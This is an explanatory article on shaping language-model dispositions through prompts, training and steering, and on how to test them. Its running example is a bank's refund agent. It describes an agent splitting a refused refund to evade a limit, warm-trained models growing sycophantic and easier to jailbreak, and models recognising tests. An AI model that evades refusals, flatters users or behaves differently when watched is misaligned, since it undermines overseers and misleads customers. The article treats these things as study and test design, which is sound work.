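| Training on examples or feedback | The model's internal connections | Until further training | The model picks up other tendencies from the examples |
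| Written character used in training | The same connections, using material generated from the statement | Until further training | The model learns a manner of speaking, or the principles conflict |
| Activation steering | The model's internal states as it runs | While the software keeps adding the change | The output becomes incoherent, or other abilities suffer |

### Persona prompts

A developer writes a description, such as "you are a patient and careful bank clerk", and the harness puts it before the customer's first message. The model generates each word from the text before it, so the description can affect every reply without changing the trained model. If the harness drops the description to make room in a long conversation, its direct effect ends.

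Later instructions can also override a persona. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues gave three small models 11 characters, including a sarcastic one and a poetic one, then told the models to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. Models given a character through a prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary helpful assistant, while models trained to have the same characters generally kept them better.

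A persona prompt can have large effects while it lasts. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, had 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash move around a two-dimensional space and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Each agent's prompt gave it a score from 0 to 1 on each Big Five trait and defined 0.5 as the human average. When agents had a record of their last interaction with each neighbour, the correlation between agreeableness and cooperation was 0.55, compared with about 0.07 for people in such dilemmas.

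The correlation is probably so high because the prompt named the trait and asked each agent to explain its decisions in terms of its personality, whereas people playing the game aren't shown their personality scores. One agent that switched to defecting wrote, "Given my high neuroticism, I am anxious about being exploited."

The prompts also had the side effect of reducing cooperation. When agents remembered only one interaction, they cooperated 26 per cent of the time with personality scores and 83 per cent without them, even though the agents with scores were, on average, as agreeable as ordinary humans. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that a few disagreeable or neurotic agents spread distrust through the group. But merely telling Gemini that it has a human-like personality could also have made it less willing to cooperate than usual. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving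 every agent a score of 0.5 on every trait. If cooperation still fell sharply, a few disagreeable or neurotic agents couldn't be the cause.

### Training on examples or feedback

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts together with the answers they want, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections to make similar answers more likely. In training from feedback, the model writes several answers, people or another model choose among them, and the algorithm makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. After either kind of training, the model shows the new tendency even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

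However, the model can learn things that the developers didn't intend. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to give warmer answers and found that the models made more mistakes. According to their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they had the replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, then fine-tuned the models on the result.

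Warmth training raised error rates on questions with checkable answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which makes the typical effect sound larger. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and was about 11 points when users stated a false belief. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models answer that it's a hoax, but the Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026) quotes a warm model's reply that calls coughing "an interesting response".

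Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies. Error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so the warm style seems to be the cause. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, and models may have learned from human writing that warmth and softened truths go together.

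A bank could easily miss this problem because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The exception was one small model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Prompts asking for warmth caused similar mistakes in the two models tested this way, though the effects were smaller and less consistent.

Warmth may not have to come with such large drawbacks. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm while calming them down, and report that this helped. A possible explanation is that ordinary warm conversations teach a model to go along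 with the user as well as to be kind, because the two nearly always occur together. Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in how often warm models refused harmful requests, so the weakness may appear only under some kinds of attack.

The bank should prepare its examples of persistence in the same way. If every example shows an agent overcoming an obstacle, the model may learn to overcome refusals too. The examples should include tasks in which the agent tries three ways around a crash, then stops and reports it when a manager says no.

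Training can also change a model when nobody is trying to give it a particular trait. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the training of Llama-3-8B on different kinds of text, such as legal, medical and literary writing. The resulting models gave different answers to a Big Five questionnaire. But Wang and colleagues' names for the models can be misleading. The "Health Advisor" got 62 per cent of health questions right on a standard test, compared with 70 per cent for the original model, and the "Legal Analyst" also did worse than the original on law.

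### A written statement of character

Developers can also write a description of the character they want and have models produce training material from it. Maiya and colleagues did this in three stages.

1. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. The humorous one, for example, said that it was not afraid to tease people gently.
2. A second model answered a set of prompts with these statements in front of it, while the model in training answered without them. The training algorithm then made the first kind of answer more likely and the second kind less likely.
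3. The partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers then trained it on these texts.

The third stage made the characters more durable. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, and the trained model then continued the conversation. A classifier predicted the intended character from the continuation. It scored between 0.66 and 0.84 out of 1 for models trained with only the first two stages, and between 0.86 and 0.95 for models trained with all three.

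But a classifier can recognise sarcasm from the wording alone. When a user asked where to buy steroids, Llama models with five different characters all declined, each in its own style. The test is therefore good evidence that a character's way of speaking lasts, but weak evidence that the character would change the model's decisions.

Another test came closer to measuring choices. A model received two trait words, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and had to adopt one without saying which. A judge model then guessed the trait from its answer. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the "loving" character. Developers can evidently give different models similar preferences about style, but the models didn't have to give anything up to make these choices.

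Maiya and colleagues conclude that all the characters except a deliberately harmful one had little effect on the models' abilities. That fits most of their results, but training Qwen 2.5 7B to have the "flourishing" character, which is supposed to tell people hard truths, lowered its score on a test of resisting common falsehoods from 54.7 to 47.9 per cent. The loving character lowered Qwen's score to 47.4 per cent, while both characters slightly raised Gemma 3 4B's score. A developer would therefore have to test each model separately, even when using the same statement.

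### Rules and broad character

The bank could write its specification as a rule ("stop after a refusal") or as part of a broader character ("respects other people's authority over their own systems"). A rule is easier to check, but an agent that splits a refused refund into smaller payments might claim to have followed it, since nobody refused any of those payments. The broader description covers this case even if nobody anticipated it, but the agent has to work out whose authority counts.

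The two best-known public specifications combine both approaches. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly explains values and reasons and relies on the model's judgement, but it also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on a ranking of instructions, where developers can override users and some rules override both. It also sets defaults that developers or users can change.

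Anthropic argues that even a narrow rule can affect a model's broader character. If a model learns to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, it may come to act as though protecting itself matters more than helping. The warmth studies make this more plausible because in them a narrow change in style affected accuracy.

There is some evidence that a very general principle can work. In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues trained models on the principle of doing what is best for humanity, and this alone prevented a range of harmful behaviour. However, more specific principles gave finer control over particular harms.

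Both kinds of specification have trouble when principles conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave 12 models scenarios in which they couldn't satisfy two legitimate principles at once. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 of these scenarios. Some disagreement was expected because the models came from four developers with different specifications. The results for five OpenAI models are more informative because the same published specification covered all five. In the scenarios where these models disagreed most, they broke the specification much more often.

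The bank's agent faces such a conflict when a customer deserves a refund that the payments system won't allow. The limit in the bank's specification resolves the conflict by setting which principle takes priority. Without that limit, telling the agent both to help customers and to respect access controls wouldn't settle what it should do.

### Activation steering

As a language model processes text, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, its internal states. To steer it towards a trait, researchers first collect pairs of texts that differ in the trait, such as one person persisting and another giving up in the same situation. They run both sets through the model and calculate the average state for each. The difference between these averages is the steering vector v. While the model is running, software replaces each state h with

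h + a × v

where a is the strength. Suppose states consisted of only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it. Then v is (2, −1), and a strength of 0.5 would change a state of (2, 2) to (3, 1.5). A negative strength pushes the model away from the trait. When the software stops adding v, the steering stops, although the model may still be influenced by what it has already written.

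The vector contains every average difference between the two sets of texts, so if the texts about persistent people are also longer, steering may make the model wordier. If a is too large, the states may become unlike any that the model learned to handle in training. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, found that stronger steering tended to lower general ability. The paper also used trait vectors to detect unwanted changes in a model's character during training, which doesn't require changing its states.

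Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, tried to find cleaner directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each state as a combination of a few features from a large set. For each Big Five trait, they looked for features that were often active in sentences describing people high in the trait and rarely active in matching sentences about people low in it, or the reverse. They kept the features that also changed the model's answers, and steered the model with one feature per trait.

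The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model chose the high-trait answer on a personality test. The first figure in each pair is for steering towards the trait and the second for steering away from it.

| Trait | No steering | Single feature | Difference vector | Valid answers with the difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71% | 78%, 63% | 81%, 42% | 99%, 99% |
| Conscientiousness | 87% | 90%, 83% | 72%, 76% | 93%, 80% |
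| Extraversion | 45% | 66%, 40% | 30%, 14% | 92%, 86% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 44%, 10% | 93%, 13% | 14%, 28% |
| Openness | 52% | 54%, 52% | 61%, 35% | 94%, 97% |

The difference vector for extraversion made the model choose fewer extraverted answers whether it pushed towards the trait or away from it. With the vector for neuroticism, only 14 per cent of the model's answers were valid, so its high score of 93 per cent is weak evidence that it worked. In one case, the model kept repeating that it felt stuck. With single features, at least 94 per cent of answers were valid, though the feature for openness had little effect. The comparison is a little unfair to difference vectors, because Zhang and colleagues tried them at only one strength in each direction, taken from earlier work. A weaker push towards neuroticism might have worked.

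The paper also reports trade-offs in the steered model's social skills. The model scored 45 per cent on regulating goals when steered away from extraversion, 39 per cent without steering and 29 per cent when steered towards extraversion. These percentages imply only about 50 questions, so the drop from 39 to 29 per cent amounts to about six answers and could easily be chance. The paper also claims that steering towards agreeableness improved anger management and that steering towards openness improved creativity, but neither score changed from the unsteered level.

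### What steering does to performance

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used another form of steering, which boosts individual neurons linked to a trait and suppresses those linked to its opposite. They steered models towards the high and low ends of each Big Five trait and gave them six ability tests. Based on research on people, they predicted, for example, that high openness would improve performance and high neuroticism would reduce it.

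The results went in the predicted direction in 14 of 19 comparisons. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, 14 or more would match about 3 per cent of the time, but the comparisons aren't independent. If steering towards low openness simply damages a model, the high-openness version will do better on nearly every test, and the same damage will count as several successful predictions. It's also unclear which comparisons make up the 19. The paper's success rates for openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism correspond to 7 of 8, 7 of 8 and 4 of 7, which already come to 18 of 23.

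A bigger problem is that opposite traits often had the same effect. In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten kinds of steering raised scores for following instructions, by 11 to 15 percentage points on average, and all ten lowered scores on a set of hard reasoning problems. If high and low conscientiousness both make a model worse at reasoning, much of the harm must come from something other than conscientiousness. Low extraversion lowered reasoning scores the most, by 39.5 points, whereas in people extraversion has almost no correlation with academic performance.

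The effects on reasoning also depended on model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, they were largest at 7 billion parameters and had mostly faded at 14 billion. Larger models may therefore be less easily damaged, but this evidence comes from only one family, whose models are all small by current standards.

Chen and colleagues propose using these effects by choosing personas to suit each question. On difficult science questions, they report a success rate of 52 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the best single persona. However, their method recommends a set of personas, and they count a success if at least one of them answers correctly, so a user would still have to know which one to believe. With four options per question, at least one of four personas guessing independently would be right 68 per cent of the time.

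A more basic limitation for the bank is that steering changes the strength of the tendency to persist, but the formula adds the same vector after a refusal as after a timeout. The harness could add the vector only when it detects a technical failure, but it would then have to recognise refusals reliably. The payments system should in any case block three linked refunds of £100.

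## Testing whether a specified disposition changes choices

Suppose the bank specifies in the agent's prompt that it should persist after technical failures and stop after refusals. To test this, the bank should run the agent with and without the specification, keeping its goal, tools and information the same. If the specification works, the agent should make the intended choice more often, and a stronger version should have a larger effect. The effect should also appear in situations that the specification doesn't mention, and the agent's other behaviour should stay the same.

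### How a test can mislead

Information in a specification can change an agent's choices in a way that looks like a change in attitude. For example, if the specification mentions a backup payments server, an agent that didn't know about the server will complete more refunds without being any more persistent. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company chose between slow, safe development and faster, unsafe development, which could make the winner lose everything. When the researchers added a card showing the payoff and risk of each choice in that round, unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 per cent, though some of this rise may be chance.

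Adding any text or training could change behaviour, regardless of the disposition it specifies. Pham and colleagues therefore included a neutral persona of matching length. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small models on medical advice. Even correct advice lowered one model's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points. Kaplan measured the effect of harmful advice by comparing it with the same amount of training on correct advice, rather than with the original model.

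The agent may change only how it talks. For example, it might promise to keep trying and then give up after one attempt, as before, so the bank should count attempts in the action log.

An agent can also seem to have the right disposition because it has become less able. If it can no longer work out how to split a refund into three payments, it will stop after a refusal whether or not it respects limits. In Kaplan's experiments, reasoning models trained on medical advice ran out of space before answering at least once on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, while the original model almost never did. A test that counted missing answers as refusals would have made these models look safer than they were. The bank should check separately that the agent can still find another route when it has permission and can tell a refusal from a crash.

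A confused agent can be mistaken for a reckless one. One small model that Pham and colleagues tested recalled the rules of the race correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. It might choose unsafe development because it has failed to track its accumulated risk.

Testing several strengths of the disposition makes it less likely that an accident of wording explains the result. The bank could allow one, three or five alternatives after a technical failure and check that the number of attempts rises with the number allowed. Attempts after a refusal should not rise, because every version requires the agent to stop at the first refusal. The bank should also test missing files and crashed browsers, because an agent that passes a test made up only of payment timeouts may have learned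 only to retry payments.

### Foraging near a predator

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, ran many of these checks for attitudes to risk. In each round of their task, an agent chose one of nine locations in a line leading towards a predator. Location L earned the agent L² points, from 1 at the safest to 81 at the most dangerous. An agent lost 10 points if attacked, and attacks were more likely closer to the predator. The agents knew the rewards and the loss but had to learn the chance of attack over 120 rounds. The predator was more dangerous in half of the rounds.

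All the agents ran on the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, with the same instructions. Only the persona text differed, and it never mentioned foraging, so the agents had to apply it to a new situation.

Okada and colleagues then fitted a model of choice to each agent's behaviour. If V is the agent's estimate of the chance that the predator won't attack, the value of location L is

V × (L²)^θ − (1 − V) × 10^θ

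where θ is the curvature from Ruth's coin toss. Suppose an agent thinks its chance of escaping attack is 0.9 at location 3 and 0.4 at location 7. With a θ of 1, the two locations are worth 7.1 and 13.6, so it should go to location 7. With a θ of 0.33, they are worth about 1.6 and 0.2, and it should stay at location 3.

Two more parameters describe learning. The learning rate is how much an agent changes its estimate after each outcome, and generalisation is how far it applies what it learned to neighbouring locations. A persona that affects only the agent's attitude to risk should change θ but not the learning rate or generalisation, so a change in either would suggest an off-target effect.

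### Three kinds of persona text

The first kind of text followed the theory of planned behaviour, which Kocielnik and colleagues also used for their questionnaires. It gave the agent an attitude to risk and an intention, such as leaning towards the bolder option. The second kind named the disposition, as in "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person". The third used statements in the style of the Big Five. Okada and colleagues wrote five levels of each, from cautious to bold, and ran ten agents at each level. The table gives the range of the averages across the five levels.

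| Text | Risk curvature (θ) | Learning rate | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude and intention | 0 to 1.34 | 0.10 to 0.73 | 0 to 0.70 |
| Named disposition | 0 to 1.35 | 0.20 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.70 |
| Big Five | 0.07 to 0.92 | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.74 |

θ rose with the level of the persona for all three kinds, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93. But the Big Five texts covered a narrower range, and none of them raised the average θ above 1, the point at which an agent is neutral about risk. This fits the weak links between broad traits and single choices in people.

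All three kinds of text changed the learning parameters, and the learning rate varied least with the Big Five texts. The narrow range of θ is therefore a better reason to avoid Big Five wording than its off-target effects on the learning parameters, which Okada and colleagues also cite as an objection.

A larger study tested eight texts of the first kind, with 50 agents each. The table shows six of them.

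| What the text tells the agent | θ | Learning rate | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option and don't gamble | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lean towards the safer option | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seek the highest average payoff, weighing gains and losses evenly | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Weigh risk and safety about equally | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Lean towards the bolder option | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Go for the bold, high-reward option | 1.46 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

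The effect is less gradual than the correlations suggest. The two most cautious texts kept every agent at location 1 in every round, and the two boldest had nearly the same effect as each other. An agent that never leaves location 1 provides almost no evidence about how it learns, so the zeros for learning in the first two rows don't mean that these agents were unable to learn.

The fall in the learning rate from 0.94 to 0.45 is harder to dismiss, because those agents did move around. Bold personas may make the model pay less attention to attacks, or bold agents may stay so far forward that their choices reveal little about what they learned. Researchers could test this by showing every agent the same 60 outcomes and then asking it to estimate the chance of attack at each location. If the estimates were the same for all the personas, the persona texts would be changing attitudes rather than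 beliefs.

For the next phase, Okada and colleagues kept the third, fourth and fifth texts in the table and called them averse, neutral and risky. The "averse" text is actually an instruction to be neutral about risk, since it tells agents to seek the highest average payoff. Agents with this text followed that instruction poorly, earning 7.7 points per round compared with 14.7 for the risky agents. The label describes how the agents behaved, which is fine for creating agents with different attitudes, but the text would have failed if the bank had written it as a specification.

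### The same agents in pairs

The researchers next put 800 agents into pairs for 60 rounds. Each agent predicted its partner's choice and then made its own, and both went to the midpoint of the two choices. The personas still affected where the agents foraged. Pairs of risky agents foraged at an average location of 7.1, and pairs with one averse and one neutral agent foraged at 4.3.

Agents moved towards their partners, as people had in the same task. However, cautious agents moved further than bold ones (0.67 of a location, against 0.36), while among people the bold moved further than the cautious (0.54, against 0.34). People also responded to each other from round to round, tending to move back by about 0.15 of a location in the round after their partner moved one location forward. The figure for agents was 0.02, which could easily be chance.

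Agents could converge without caring about each other's choices. A cautious agent with a bold partner sees what happens further forward, and if it finds fewer attacks than it expected, it has a selfish reason to move. To account for this, Okada and colleagues fitted a model that included both what agents learned from shared outcomes and how much weight they gave to the partner's expected choice. A weight of 0 means ignoring that expected choice, and 1 means always following it. The weight averaged 0.21 for agents and 0.34 for people.

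This comparison depends partly on how the researchers paired the agents. The average weight was 0.39 when an averse agent had a neutral partner, but 0.00 when a neutral agent had a risky partner, so a different mix of pairs would have changed the overall figure. The lack of reciprocity seems the more reliable difference. Recording only where the pairs ended up would have hidden it and made the agents look much like people.

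All of this comes from one model, but Pham and colleagues' results suggest that risk personas also affect others. Moving from the most cautious of six personas to the boldest increased unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points in all seven models on which they tried the full range. The same text can therefore affect one model much more than another.

### An invented test of the refund agent

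The figures in this example are invented. The bank gives its agent refund tasks, some with a technical failure and some with a refusal. The agent tries again after 60 per cent of the failures without the specification and 85 per cent with it. But the specification also makes the agent more likely to look for another way to get the same result after a refusal, which it does 20 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent.

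The specification has failed. Stopping after a refusal is a limit, so the useful rise of 25 points doesn't make up for the harmful rise of 15. An overall persistence score could easily hide this failure. The average of the two rates rose from 32.5 to 52.5 per cent, which looks like success if the bank wanted persistence.

The bank should next find out whether the agent recognises refusals. If it mistakes "this refund needs a manager's approval" for a system fault, clearer messages may help. If it recognises the refusal and still splits the refund, the bank needs to change the specification or the training.

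### How many runs the test needs

A standard approximation, which the software library *evalci* (2026) also uses, gives the number of runs needed in each condition. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from a rate of p to a rate of q, with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the bank needs

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

Detecting the rise from 5 to 20 per cent after refusals requires 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.16) / 0.0225, or about 73 runs with the specification and 73 without. Detecting a rise from 5 to 7 per cent requires about 2,200 of each.

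Detecting the improvement after technical failures would take only 47 runs per condition, but a test of that size would miss the harmful rise nearly four times in ten. The bank should plan enough runs to detect the smallest side effect it is unwilling to accept, which will usually take more runs than detecting the benefit.

The estimate of 73 runs is a little low. At a rate of 5 per cent, the bank would see only about four violations in that many runs, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that approximations like the one used here are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. A common correction for small counts raises the estimate to about 88.

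A specification may have changed an agent's choices even if the test result isn't statistically significant. If the agent broke the limit in 4 of 73 runs both with and without the specification, the true rate could still have risen by about 7 percentage points. Kaplan recommends reporting how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan also compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by chance. If they differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the test.

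### Runs that are not independent

These calculations assume that every run is independent, but ten runs of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together. If each task has m runs and the results of runs on the same task correlate ρ, the bank has to multiply the required number of runs by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten runs per task and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so matching 73 independent runs takes about 270 runs, spread over 27 tasks. Ten tasks with the same ρ could never provide the equivalent of more than about 33 independent runs (10 / 0.3), however often they were repeated.

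Such correlations can be large. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a model's accuracy on sets of 100 maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 when each set had ten problems from each of ten templates. In Kaplan's tests, asking the same question in different words up to tripled the variance of a comparison.

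The bank can reduce the problem by running both conditions on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty. It still needs a variety of tasks, since the specification may affect some much more than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to adjust the margin of error for related questions.

Whether observations count as independent also depends on the claim. Okada and colleagues' 800 paired agents are strong evidence about how Llama-3.3-70B behaves with three particular texts in this task. But all 800 are runs of one model, so the sample size is one for a claim about language models in general.

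### When the model recognises a test

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it examined differed between test and real-use prompts. Neither result shows that models consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or that recognising a test changes their behaviour.

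An agent that behaves better when it suspects a test may distort the comparison between conditions, even if it suspects one equally often with and without the specification. For example, if the agent never seeks another route after a refusal that looks staged, the bank would record 0 per cent in both conditions, however many violations the specification causes in real use.

A change to the agent can also change how often it suspects a test. The original model in Kaplan's study mentioned being tested in response to 11 to 15 per cent of questions. This rose to 34 per cent after training on risky financial advice, and to 75 per cent when the prompt contained 100 examples of harmful medical advice. Behaviour didn't change more or less on the questions that looked most like tests than on the rest, which is somewhat reassuring. But that comparison used only 30 questions, and nearly all the questions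 in the study looked like tests.

The bank could make its test harder for the agent to recognise by replaying real refund cases in a copy of its payments system and wording refusals the way its managers do. After release, the bank could compare the test results with logs of the agent's real use. If the agent stopped after 99 per cent of refusals in the test but only 90 per cent in real use, one possible explanation would be that it recognised the test. Another would be that the cases differed.

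### Changing the harness

A disposition can also appear or disappear when the bank changes how it runs the model. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and then asked whether it would take more resources or access than its task needed. When the model could reason before answering, it declined about as often as a model trained only on correct advice (a difference of 1.2 points). With reasoning switched off, it declined 30 points less often. If a bank tested the model with reasoning on and later switched reasoning off to save money, its test would not have measured the disposition of the system in use.

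Names can also affect a model's choices. Pham and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the same game through different stories. Six of the stories changed one model's choices when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. The model had failed a test of whether it understood the game, so this difference may reflect confusion more than attitudes to risk. Still, a new harness could rename the agent's tools or reword its error messages, and the bank shouldn't assume the specification will have the same effect afterwards.

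To check, the bank would run four conditions: the old and new harness, each with and without the specification. If the agent breaks the limit more often in the new harness even without the specification, the harness is a problem. If the specification increases violations only in the new harness, the problem is the combination of the two. Because the bank is now comparing two differences, each with its own error, detecting a gap between them as large as the original effect takes about twice as many runs in each condition and four times as many in total.
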